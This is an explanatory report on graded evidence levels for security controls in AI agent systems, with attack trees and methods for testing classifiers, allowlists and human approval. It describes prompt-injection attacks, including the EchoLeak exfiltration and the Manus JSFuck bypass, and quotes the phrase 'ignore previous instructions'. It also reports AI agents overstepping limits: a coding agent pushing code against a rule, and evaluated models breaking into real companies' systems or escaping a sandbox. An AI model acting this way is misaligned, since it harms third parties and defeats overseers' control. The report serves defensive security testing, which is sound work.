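# Verification levels for security controls in AI agent systems: from assumed to regression-tested

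## The five verification levels and the problem they address

A verification level is a label that records the strongest current evidence that a security safeguard works. In *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations* (2026), the security architect Christian Schneider proposes five levels for systems built around AI agents: assumed, design-reviewed, lab-validated, end-to-end validated and regression-tested. He calls them "evidence levels". The labels go on attack trees, the diagrams security teams use to work out how someone might attack a system and which safeguard is meant to block each step. Without the labels, a reader can't tell from the diagram whether the team tested its safeguards last week or never.

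### Controls, agents and prompt injection

Security people call a safeguard a control. The *security control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions, most of which describe a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Examples include a spam filter, a permission check, and a rule that a second person must approve large payments.

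In ordinary software, developers write the sequence of steps in advance. An AI agent leaves part of that sequence to a model, usually a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained to continue text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's ASD's ACSC and five other national cyber agencies, lists the parts around the model: external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox, opens a file or sends a message. The model runs in a loop. Schneider's slides for the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, *Every Component Passed Review*, divide the loop into thinking (deciding what to do next), acting (calling a tool) and observing (reading the result). It repeats until the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that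 identical-looking prompts can still produce different actions, because the model's output has a random component and the surrounding context changes. One successful test therefore proves less about an agent than it would about ordinary software such as a payroll program.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in material that an AI system will process, and the system treats that text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's LLM that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Developers can properly fix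 this vulnerability because a database can keep commands and data apart. An LLM has no such separation because it receives one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one). David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises developers to rely more on deterministic, non-LLM safeguards that limit what the system can do. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

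A deterministic control makes the same decision on the same input. For example, an allowlist permits messages to the addresses on the list and refuses all others. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier built on a language model, stops an attack only some of the time. One of Schneider's examples is a content filter that blocks 85% of injection attempts. The remaining 15% is the filter's bypass rate, which an attacker can exploit by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

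A deterministic control can still be ineffective. A filter that rejects any email containing "ignore previous instructions" is consistent, but, as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to rephrase the instruction.

### Where the controls sit on an attack tree

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and breaks it into the steps that lead there. Each step is a node, and a sequence of nodes that reaches the goal is a path. The attacker must complete every step joined by an AND, but needs only one of the steps joined by an OR.

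*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) gives an attack tree in which the attacker wants to steal a developer's credentials and use them to deploy code with a back door. Four conditions must all hold (an AND): the developer installs a malicious tool server, malicious instructions reach the agent, the server can read stored credentials, and the agent can connect to a machine the attacker controls. To get the instructions to the agent, the attacker can either write them into the tool's description from the start or tamper with a legitimate tool after the developer has approved it (an OR).

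This logic determines how much a control protects. A network rule that reliably blocks the outbound connection stops the whole attack, because the attack needs every step in an AND. A check of tool descriptions at installation covers only one of the two OR routes and leaves the other open. Teams write each control next to the node it guards so they can see where several paths rely on the same control, or where a path has only one.

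### Controls that nobody has tried

The argument for drawing whole paths comes from attacks such as EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated against Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. Schneider's slides go through it step by step. An email containing invisible text sits unopened in the user's mailbox. Days later, the user asks Copilot to summarise recent mail. Copilot retrieves the planted email and follows the hidden instructions to build an image link with confidential mail content in the web address. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that content to the attacker. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its servers.

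Schneider argues that a team reviewing one component at a time would have approved them all. The mailbox connection required authentication, a filter screened the retrieved content, only authorised users could reach the model, and the tool connectors had permission checks. This is his reconstruction of what a typical review might conclude, and he cites no record of Microsoft's own review. The general point holds without one, because reviewers who examine each component separately cannot see a sequence that runs across all of them.

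Drawing the sequence as a tree fixes that, but it doesn't show whether the controls along the path work. Schneider says teams spend days in threat-modelling workshops, file the results and move on to the next piece of development. When somebody does test the controls, the bypass rates are surprising, or several barriers meant to back each other up all fail against the same planted text. He calls an unverified attack tree "a diagram of assumptions". He gives no figures for how often any of this happens, so his complaint is best read as one consultant's experience.

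At least one public case is similar. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the AI agent Manus already had a safeguard that detected instructions hidden in email and notified the owner. Researchers at Salt Labs tested it through Manus's Gmail connection, and an ordinary hidden prompt triggered the safeguard. They then encoded a simple JavaScript statement in JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with very few distinct characters. The agent decoded the text and ran it before the notification arrived. A patch has since fixed the vulnerability. A team that wrote "detects hidden instructions and alerts the owner" beside that node would have described the safeguard accurately but been wrong to rely on it, because the alert came too late to stop the code from running.

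Schneider also thinks the problem has become more urgent. While he was writing, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic warned that safeguards that work mainly by making attacks slow and tedious may become considerably weaker against attackers who have such models. A control that can be bypassed 15% of the time hinders a person who spends hours on each attempt far more than a program that tries thousands of variants overnight.

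### The scale

The labels come in the sixth and last step of Schneider's testing method, after the team has chosen its controls, tested them and updated the tree with the results. He defines all five labels in one sentence, and the questions and records in the table follow from those definitions. He calls a focused test of a single control a micro simulation. A path-level drill runs an attack along a whole path in the assembled system.

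| Verification level | Schneider's definition | Question it answers | Evidence on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | No testing yet | Has anyone named a control for this step? | The entry on the attack tree |
| Design-reviewed | Architecture analysis only | Would the control stop the attack if it worked as drawn? | Review notes: what the reviewers examined and which weaknesses they found |
| Lab-validated | Passed a micro simulation under controlled conditions | Does the control, tested by itself, stop the attacks sent to it? | Test inputs, set-up and results; for a probabilistic control, a bypass rate |
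| End-to-end validated | Confirmed in a path-level drill | Does the control hold when the attack arrives through the rest of the system? | A log of the drill, from the first step to the point where the attack stopped |
| Regression-tested | Verified across multiple system versions | Does the control still hold after the system has changed? | Results of the same tests for each version |

The biggest jump is from design-reviewed to lab-validated, because lab-validated is the first level at which somebody has attacked the control. At the lower levels, people have only thought about it, perhaps very carefully.

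"Regression-tested" is the hardest label to place. The first four levels rise in a fairly natural order, from no evidence to evidence from the assembled system. The fifth requires verification across multiple versions, but Schneider's wording leaves open which test a team has to repeat. A filter that passes the same isolated test on six successive releases meets the definition even if nobody ever runs the full attack, so it can be "regression-tested" without having earned the fourth label. Anyone who assumes that each level includes the ones below it will give that filter too much credit. A team can avoid the confusion by recording which test it repeated and on how many versions (Schneider sets no minimum).

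The scale has no label for failure. When a control fails its test, Schneider wants the team to flag the node for repair and set its priority according to what the path could lead to and whether later controls compensate. Each organisation decides what counts as a pass. He mentions a residual bypass rate under 5% for high-impact paths and under 15% for medium-impact ones, but describes such thresholds as policy choices that are not based on any industry norm. A label can also lapse, so he wants teams to re-verify high-impact nodes after major changes, namely model updates, new tool integrations and modified prompt templates.

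### From ransomware drills to agents

The testing method predates its use on AI agents. Schneider developed it with Kevin Ott, a senior red team engineer at the German firm Exploit Labs, and they presented it at the DeepSec security conference in 2023 as "micro attack simulations". Sanna (2023) interviewed them before the talk for *Improving Cyber Resilience Through Micro Attack Simulations*. A red team attacks an organisation the way a real adversary would. Schneider and Ott had noticed that organisations still building up their security lacked both the resources and the experience for a full red team exercise, so they proposed testing one control, or a few, at a time, with an attack tree to keep track of the wider picture.

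Their case study was large for a "micro" simulation. It simulated a ransomware attack on a company's servers, with real encryption of data, several compromised machines, ransom notes, and ransom emails to the organisation's press contacts to test whether its crisis procedures worked. The pair also counted people and procedures as controls, and warned that an escalation process that starts too late can make good technical defences useless. *Micro attack simulations* (Schneider, 2023), Schneider's own edition of the interview, adds that such tests reveal gaps that audits miss. Neither version contains a scale for grading the results.

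*Threat modeling agentic AI*, from February 2026, applied attack trees to AI agents. Schneider divides an agent into five zones where an attack can enter or spread: inputs, planning, tool execution, memory, and messages between agents. The team walks through attack scenarios that cross the zones and turns the most dangerous ones into trees. He suggests finding the goal at the top of a tree by writing a user story from the attacker's perspective ("As a…, I want to…, so that…"). The current version of the post, revised since February, has eight steps, including a round of what-if questions in which the team asks what would happen if someone bypassed or misconfigured each control, or if the attacker knew about it and adapted. The team answers by reasoning, so this exercise would qualify a control as "design-reviewed" at most on the later scale.

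The April 2026 post combined the two approaches. The tree shows which controls matter most, a micro simulation shows how one of them performs, and the result becomes a label on the tree.

The scale is a practitioner's proposal, published on its author's own website, and unlike some older assurance scales it is not a formal standard. Schneider also benefits commercially if readers distrust their untested diagrams, since the April post closes with an offer of workshops that combine attack trees with micro simulations, and the February post with an offer of security assessments. The April post reports no trial of the scale in a real organisation. None of this makes the five definitions wrong, but so far only his reasoning supports them.

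### The email assistant

Schneider applies his method to a type of assistant that many companies now use. It processes email, retrieves internal documents, drafts replies, schedules meetings and can send messages. An attacker emails the company a message containing hidden instructions. When a user later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it reads the instructions and plans instead to extract sensitive attachments and forward them. It opens the files with one tool and sends them out with another.

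The assistant is a good target because it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages outside the company. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Schneider, who borrows the term, recommends that designers remove one of the three from any session that has them all. This assistant keeps all three, so its security depends on its five controls, one for each step the attacker must complete.

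| Node | What has to happen for the attack to proceed | Control | How the control works | Verification level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planted text survives email ingestion | Content scan | Searches incoming mail for text that looks like an instruction | Assumed |
| 2 | The assistant retrieves the text into the model's context | Provenance and trust filter | Tags each piece of text with its source and blocks low-trust text that contains instruction-like patterns | Assumed |
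| 3 | The agent's planning shifts to the attacker's goal | Goal-lock classifier | Compares the agent's plan with its assigned task and flags a deviation | Assumed |
| 4 | The agent selects the file-access tool | Tool-scope restriction | Allows only the tools that the current task needs, which for an email summary excludes file access | Assumed |
| 5 | The agent sends the data to an external recipient | Egress allowlist with human approval | Lets data go only to listed destinations and holds outbound email until a person approves it | Assumed (both parts) |

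Five controls on one path sounds like plenty. The attacker has to get past every one of them, so a single control that never failed would be enough. The tool-scope restriction and the egress allowlist have the best claim to that role, since ordinary code can enforce both and no wording in an email changes what the code does. (For the tool-scope restriction this holds only if the surrounding program, and not the model, determines which task is under way.)

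The others give weaker guarantees. The content scan and the trust filter both look for text that resembles an instruction, so one rewording might get past both. The goal-lock classifier is probabilistic. Schneider supposes a 15% bypass rate for it in the April post, while his conference slides describe a goal-lock guardrail that blocks only about 70% of attempts. He reports no test behind either number.

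Node 5 has two safeguards, which could get different labels. The human approval safeguard depends on what the reviewer sees. Schneider, in *Securing Agentic AI Cheat Sheet*, recommends that the approval screen show the action's exact target and arguments. A reviewer who sees only a request to send an email to an external recipient has very little information on which to base a decision.

All five controls start at "assumed" because so far nobody has done more than write them down. EchoLeak is a reason not to trust even the allowlist on sight, though most readers probably would. Schneider's slides list several ways out for stolen data, including a web address on a content delivery network that the allowlist permits, and an allowlist working as intended will let that request through.

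## From assumed to design-reviewed: stating what a control must do and examining its design

A typical entry beside a node on an attack tree is "egress filtering", which means that someone intends to filter traffic leaving the system. The entry doesn't specify which traffic is filtered, where the filter sits or what happens to a message it catches. Almost any design would satisfy such an entry, so a reviewer can't find fault with it. The first step in moving a control beyond "assumed" is therefore to rewrite the entry as a control claim, a testable statement of what the control does, under which conditions and how often it may fail.

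### Writing the claim for node 5

Before each micro simulation, Schneider wants the team to define the exact assertion under test, the tester's access, and the criteria for success and failure. A claim covers most of this if it includes a condition, an enforcement point (the component that makes the decision and can stop the action), an expected result, and a tolerated failure rate.

Node 5 of the email assistant is where data leaves the company, and its entry reads "egress allowlist with human approval". Naming the enforcement point exposes a problem. If the allowlist sits in the network filtering layer, where Schneider's proposed test sends its requests, it won't stop an email to an attacker. The assistant sends email through the company's own mail server, which has to be on the list, and the filter checks the server's address, not the recipient's. Human approval covers email but not web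 requests. The two safeguards are supposed to back each other up, but they cover different exits, so each exit has only one safeguard.

The team can fix the email side by making the mail service check recipients against its own list. Node 5 then needs three claims. The wording and figures below are examples.

| Part of the claim | Web requests | Email recipients | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
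| Condition | The assistant tries to connect to an unlisted host, whatever text it has read | The assistant submits a message with an unlisted address in any recipient field | The assistant submits a message to a listed outside address, with an attachment the user didn't ask it to send |
| Enforcement point | A network gateway outside the assistant's own machine | The mail service, acting on the final message | An approval service that holds the message |
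| Expected result | The gateway refuses the connection before any data leaves, and logs the attempt | The mail service rejects the message and logs it | The reviewer sees the recipient, text and attachments, and refuses; no answer within an hour counts as a refusal |
| Tolerated failure rate | None | None | Reviewers approve under 5% of such messages |

"None" is the right tolerance for the two lists because they are deterministic, so one unlisted address that gets through disproves the claim. The approval claim needs a percentage because people get tired and click "approve". The mechanical part of approval, holding each message until somebody decides, should also have a tolerance of "none". The 5% is one of Schneider's sample thresholds.

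With the claims written out, the team can also see that none of them covers confidential data sent in a web request to a listed host. A request to the content delivery network in Schneider's slides would satisfy the first claim and still carry the data out. The team can add a control that inspects content, or accept the risk and write that down.

### Which controls to verify first

A large tree holds more controls than most teams have time to test. Schneider gives six criteria for choosing among them.

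Schneider would first test the points where several paths converge and the controls that are the only barrier on their path, because he thinks these give the most information per test. A result at a point of convergence applies to every path through it. In the email assistant this point is node 2, since planted emails, poisoned internal documents and tampered responses from other services all reach the model through the same retrieval step. When a control is the only barrier on its path, nothing behind it will catch what it misses.

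Probabilistic controls, such as the goal-lock classifier at node 3, are on the list because a diagram can't show their failure rate, so testers have to probe them many times to measure it. Claimed backups, such as Schneider's example of node 5, are on the list because several controls may all miss the same attack. To check a backup, the tester has to send it the cases that the primary control lets through, since attacks that the primary control already stops prove very little about the backup.

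He also singles out places where one component acts with another's authority, such as a handoff between agents or a tool that runs with the user's permissions. An attacker who can influence the request can use that authority without holding it, a problem known as the confused deputy. The assistant's file and mail tools are exposed to this problem because they act with an employee's access on instructions that may have come from a stranger's email.

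The remaining criterion concerns steps that must all succeed for the attack to continue. Any one control that holds closes such a path, so a team that wants to know whether the path is closed should test the control most likely to hold. Schneider instead advises testing the weakest, because the path is closed if that one holds. On the email path, the weakest control is probably the content scan at node 1. Some rewording will probably beat it, and the team will then know no more than before about whether the attack can reach the end. Testing the weakest control is useful for finding out how many of the five barriers are real.

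Schneider picks nodes 2, 3 and 5 for his own micro simulations. Node 4, the tool-scope restriction, is also a good candidate. It guards delegated authority, it should be deterministic, and if it works, the attacker never gets the attachments. It is also easy to test: the tester requests a file during an email summary and checks whether the system refuses.

When two nodes seem equally urgent, Schneider suggests consulting MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Since October 2025, ATLAS has recorded whether researchers have shown a technique to be feasible, red teams have used it successfully, or it has appeared in a real incident. Nodes exposed to techniques from real incidents take priority.

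### Reviewing the design

A review usually takes far less effort than a test, so a team can review every control and test only those with the highest priority. NIST's guide to assessing controls, Special Publication 800-53A, has three assessment methods, whose definitions are reproduced in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*. To *examine* is to review, inspect, observe, study or analyse something. To *interview* is to hold discussions with individuals or groups in the organisation. To *test* is to exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare what happens with what should happen. Organisations can tailor the guide's procedures to their own risk tolerance, according to Pillitteri's abstract for the fifth revision.

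The "design-reviewed" level relies on examination and interviews, and testing begins at the next level. O'Reilly's *Assessment Method Definitions, Applicable Objects, and Attributes*, taken from an older revision of NIST's guide, lists not only designs and policies as things to examine, but also working mechanisms in hardware and software, and activities such as system administration. A reviewer who reads the mail service's source code has better evidence than one who reads a slide about it, though both reviews get the same label. Assessors following the guide also choose how thorough to be. The Art of Service's *Depth and Coverage Considerations in Tailoring* lists the grades as basic, focused and comprehensive, and says the choice should match the assurance the organisation needs.

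**The reviewer traces every route to the protected action**, starting from the action itself (here, data leaving the company) and working backwards to everything that could cause it. The most obvious route is the send function. The assistant also schedules meetings, and an invitation to an outside address can carry text and files. It drafts replies, which an employee may send without reading closely. Its answers appear in the employee's browser, and in EchoLeak the browser made the outbound request, so a gateway beside the assistant could not have blocked it. Any route that passes none of the three enforcement points is a finding. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends similar mapping of unauthorised communication, along with a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any network access the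 agent needs. It addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say some of it may also apply to those who deploy them.

**A design review should check that enforcement lies outside the model's judgement.** A developer can write "never send attachments to external recipients" in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every task, or can have the mail service reject any message with a recipient who is not on an approved list. A diagram may show both as "blocks external attachments". But the model reads the prompt rule in the same stream of text as an attacker's email, and may follow either. The mail service's check runs after the model has produced its output, and persuasive wording has no effect on it.

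Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* gives a first-hand example of the weaker kind of rule. After a developer's coding agent pushed code unasked, he added a rule in capitals to a file the agent read at the start of every session, telling it never to push code without explicit instruction. The agent then did it once more. It still had permission to push, while the automated gates elsewhere in his pipeline held. This is one developer's anecdote, but official advice in ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* also cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. A prompt rule is still worth having, since it may make unwanted attempts rarer, but it shouldn't be the enforcement point in a claim that tolerates no failures.

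**The reviewer should check that the model can't change or avoid the control.** Suppose the mail service builds its recipient list from the employee's address book, and the assistant can add contacts. The model can then put the attacker on the list, even though the check itself is ordinary code on a server. The reviewer should also ask whether the assistant could approve its own message in the approval service, and whether it has credentials that would let it reach another mail server. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a five-point scale for how strongly a rule is enforced. Zero is no enforcement. At one, the restricted program can ignore the rule or route around it. At two, software that the program can't bypass from inside enforces the rule, though an operator could reconfigure it. At three, the operating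 system's kernel enforces it irreversibly, and at four the limit is structural. An address list that the assistant can edit belongs near the bottom of that scale.

The reviewer should check that the control **fails safe**, meaning that the action stops when the control breaks. For example, if the recipient list won't load, the mail service should reject every outside message. Developers are often tempted to let the messages through instead, because users complain within minutes if a fault blocks all email, but nobody complains if it lets everything through. To check this, the reviewer should find the code that handles a timeout, an empty list and an unreadable attachment.

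**The review should check permissions, logs and ownership.** The assistant's account should have only the access its tasks require, so it should not be able to send from any mailbox in the company. Logs should record refusals as well as messages sent, with the final recipient and the approver's name. They should be kept where the assistant can't write. ASD (2026) recommends logging, auditing and accountability mechanisms for agents, and validating third-party tools before deployment. A named person should maintain each list, and another should read the alerts.

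Interviews are most useful for this last step. A reviewer can ask the developer which people are allowed to add a destination, then ask the administrator who actually adds them the same question. If the answers differ, the written design is probably out of date. The reviewer can also ask when someone last made an exception and whether anyone removed it afterwards.

The review should leave enough on file for another person to repeat it:

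- the claims, with a date and version
- the map of routes, including those that pass no control
- the code, settings and permissions the reviewers read, with their version numbers
- interview notes with names, roles and dates
- weaknesses found, and who will fix them
- everything the reviewers took on trust

An outside standard may require some of the same documents. Schneider points to AIUC-1, a security standard for AI agents that independent auditors certify. One of its evidence items is the configuration that shows which services, interfaces and tool servers an agent may reach. Teams are likely to skip the last item on the list because it feels like an admission, but testers can use it to decide where to start.

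### What a review can't show

Even a thorough review leaves three questions open. The running system's settings may differ from the ones the reviewers read, because somebody changed them by hand or the deployment didn't apply them. Reviewers can't tell from a classifier's description how it will respond to a new sentence, so they can't supply a bypass rate for node 3. They can also trace only the connections that somebody drew or mentioned. If another team has given the assistant a translation service that sends text to an outside company, and nobody at the review knows about it, the map of routes will look complete even though it omits that service.

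In the summer of 2026, AI developers found that the first kind of gap had left some of their own test environments open to the internet.

### The test environments that were not isolated

Before release, developers measure how good a model is at hacking. A common method is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find hidden information in a simulated network. The developers switch off some of the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability, so safety depends heavily on how well the exercise is isolated from other systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both used exercises built by a specialist company, Irregular.

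Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations that the company had assumed were cut off from the internet. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines with a live connection, and neither Anthropic nor the other company involved knew. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. In the most serious one, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

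OpenAI (2026) reported the same fault. Its models had also been told there was no internet access, and one attacked a real website because the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites. Its review of this name missed the real domain, which was not widely known.

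Irregular traces all the public disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three July incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. The Record noted that Irregular's post didn't include the total number of incidents. All three companies agree that the internet connection was open by mistake.

None of them published a verification level for the isolation. On Schneider's scale it would have been "assumed", or "design-reviewed" if somebody had studied the network plan. What was missing was a simple test in which someone inside the environment, in the configuration about to run, tries to reach a harmless outside address by every available route. Every attempt should fail. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Interviews might also have helped. Anthropic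 partly blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and a reviewer who asked both companies who had closed the connection, and how they knew, might have got two different answers.

Watching the models was a poor substitute for that test. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were full of attacks the models were supposed to make. A reviewer sampling transcripts could easily have seen nothing wrong. A connection attempt would have exposed the open route without waiting for a model to find it.

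Anthropic ran into a similar difficulty when it searched for further cases. According to its later alignment assessment, the July search covered transcripts in which the company believed a model could have had internet access, but missed a set in which models turned out to have access too. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

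The same assessment withdraws part of the July account, in which Anthropic had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers replayed parts of one run with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is another reason not to let enforcement depend on the model's judgement.

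Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside evaluators to run cyber tests without internet access by default and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A monitor must be able to end a run that leaves its scope. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. Irregular plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions with its customers and to revalidate exercises before each run. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. OpenAI responded in August by promising to review how it arranges third-party testing, including what isolation it expects.

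SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that customers could require evaluators to identify which customers' runs went through a bad configuration, even if the evaluator discovers it three months later. To do this, the evaluator needs a record of the configuration for each run.

OpenAI's better-known incident that summer was a different kind of failure, because the isolation existed. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), OpenAI announced on 21 July that some of its models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A tester who tried an ordinary outside connection would probably have seen the connection fail and recorded a pass. Checking the configuration would have caught the Irregular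 fault, but finding an unknown vulnerability takes a person or model that actively tries to break out. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model under test try to break out before an evaluation begins, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

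## Lab validation: testing one control directly and measuring its bypass rate

A control becomes "lab-validated" when someone attacks it under controlled conditions and it performs as well as claimed. Schneider recommends testing at direct access, where the tester sends inputs straight to the control and skips the controls before it. To test the goal-lock classifier at node 3 of the email assistant, the tester calls the classifier's interface instead of sending an email.

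Suppose the tester sent 300 planted emails instead, and the two earlier controls stopped 95% of them. Only 15 would reach the classifier, too few to measure its bypass rate precisely. If the tester attacks the classifier directly, all 300 attempts count, but the result depends on an assumption about what reaches the classifier, which only a test of the whole path can check.

### Testing the goal-lock classifier

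The claim is that the classifier flags a plan before the agent carries it out if the plan includes an action the user's task doesn't call for. The classifier may miss at most 20% of such plans and wrongly flag at most 2% of legitimate ones. These limits are examples. A 20% miss rate is high, but a team might accept it if nodes 4 and 5 are strong.

The test assumes that planted text has already passed nodes 1 and 2 and changed the agent's plan, so the tester needs examples of changed plans. Plans written by hand may look nothing like what the agent produces. It is safer to run the agent in a closed test environment with the first two controls switched off, feed it emails containing planted text and save the plans it makes. The tester then sends those plans to the classifier, using the same model version, instructions and settings as the live system.

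**The attack families.** Schneider suggests attacks that vary in subtlety, encoding and indirection. For this classifier, the tester might collect:

- plans that openly pursue another goal
- plans that present the theft as part of the task ("attach the source files so the recipient can check the summary")
- plans that spread the theft over several harmless-looking steps
- plans containing a note meant for the classifier, such as a false statement that the user has already approved everything

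The choice of attack family can greatly change the measured bypass rate. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in long documents, includes a test in which a small DeepSeek model summarised emails. Between 34% and 79% of attacks succeeded, depending on how the attacker phrased the planted instruction, and instructions that claimed authority succeeded most often. A tester who left out that family would have reported about half the true danger, so each family needs its own result next to the overall rate.

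**Harmless inputs.** A classifier that flags every plan has a bypass rate of zero but is useless. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested two simple defences together, a cautionary instruction in the prompt and a keyword filter. They stopped every attack, but also all 20 legitimate tasks. The harmless test set should therefore include plans that resemble attacks. For example, if a user asks the assistant to summarise a thread and send the contract to an outside lawyer, the classifier should allow the plan even though it looks a lot like theft.

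The tester has to define a bypass before the run. In this test, a bypass occurs when the classifier passes a plan containing an action the task doesn't call for. The definition also has to cover timeouts, which count as bypasses if the assistant goes ahead whenever the classifier fails to answer.

Some attacks that a classifier misses would never have worked. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, therefore runs the attacks on live models and checks whether the models obey. A simple program checks for attacks that leave a clear sign, such as emoji in the output or a reply in the wrong language, and another language model judges the rest. Because models sometimes do what the attacker wants without being attacked, the study also runs the same documents without the planted text and subtracts the resulting rate. In the *LongPIBench* email test, the attacker's goal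 occurred in 2% of cases with no attack.

The tester should also run the attacks with the control switched off. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating AI systems, gives a hypothetical example in which 12 of 40 attacks succeed without a control and 1 of 80 succeeds with it. If none had succeeded without the control, the second result would not show whether the control works.

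Srivastava recommends setting the maximum tolerable bypass rate before the test, because a team that has measured 15% can easily persuade itself that 15% is fine. The upper end of the confidence interval must also be at or below that limit. Otherwise the claim stays "unresolved", even if the measured rate is within the limit.

The tester needs to check the test equipment before starting. In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how well language models write tests for security flaws in chip designs. They made 1,860 requests, and the model provider accepted 1,857 of the responses, but only nine were usable. The program that ran the tests enforced a rule about resetting the chip that nobody had included in the instructions to the models. Even the researchers' own sample response broke it. They reported the run as a failure of the instrument and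 drew no conclusion about the models.

In a classifier test, the same kind of fault would make the control look more effective than it is. If the interface rejects an attempt as malformed, the classifier never sees it, but a carelessly written script counts it as a blocked attack. To catch this, the tester can send two plans through the whole set-up, one that the classifier must flag and one that it must allow, then confirm in the classifier's log that both arrived. Every scheduled attempt should stay in the record, including errors, as it did in the chip study, so that nobody is tempted to drop inconvenient results.

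### Testing the allowlist

The email allowlist at node 5 is deterministic, so sending the same message 300 times gives the same result every time. Sending to 3,000 random unlisted addresses isn't much more informative, because the code handles them all the same way. The tester should look for boundary cases, which are inputs the code might handle differently.

| Test message | Expected result | Mistake that another result would reveal |
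|---|---|---|
| Listed address in the "To" field | Sent | The list blocks legitimate mail |
| Unlisted address in the "To" field | Rejected | Nothing enforces the list |
| Listed address in "To", unlisted address in "Bcc" | Rejected | The check reads only one field |
| Two addresses in one field, the second unlisted | Rejected | The check reads only the first address |
| Domain that begins with the name of a listed domain but belongs to someone else | Rejected | The check compares only part of the name |
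| Calendar invitation to an unlisted address | Rejected | Invitations take another route |
| Any outside message while the list is unavailable | Rejected | The control fails open |

One attempt per row is usually enough, but a few repeats under heavy load are worthwhile because timeouts can make even simple code behave inconsistently.

Yin's experiment contained the kind of mistake that such a table can reveal. One defence was a gate that compared recipients with an approved list. It looked for fields named "recipient", "to", "account", "target" or "email". But the email tool in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks for agents, uses fields named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". The gate therefore never checked an email, and it produced no error. One test message with an unlisted address in "bcc" would have revealed the problem. The gate also let password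 changes through because they have no recipient, and all three attacks that beat the defence in the banking tasks were password changes.

Schneider would also test what the node 5 claims don't cover, by sending data out through permitted domains or hiding it in requests that look legitimate. A leak by either route wouldn't disprove the claims, but it should be recorded.

Testing the control directly also keeps the model's refusals from affecting the result. An SC Media advisory on AI security testing recommends simulating a model that cooperates with the forbidden request and confirming that the system still blocks the action. For example, if a tester asks the assistant to email a stranger and it declines, the tester still doesn't know whether the mail service would have blocked the message. The tester can find out by submitting the message directly to the mail service.

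Human approval, like the classifier, needs repeated trials because people are inconsistent. The team can slip hijacked messages into a reviewer's ordinary queue and count how many the reviewer approves.

### Software for the attempts

Three open-source tools can generate and send attacks. Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* rewrites attacks into other encodings and languages, sends them to a target and scores the replies. It reached version 1.0.0 in July 2026, and version 1.1.0 followed on 4 September, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026), which predates both releases, found that PyRIT had no native support for running agents, calling tools or checking whether a system enforces its permissions. It therefore suits the classifier at node 3 better than the tool restriction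 at node 4.

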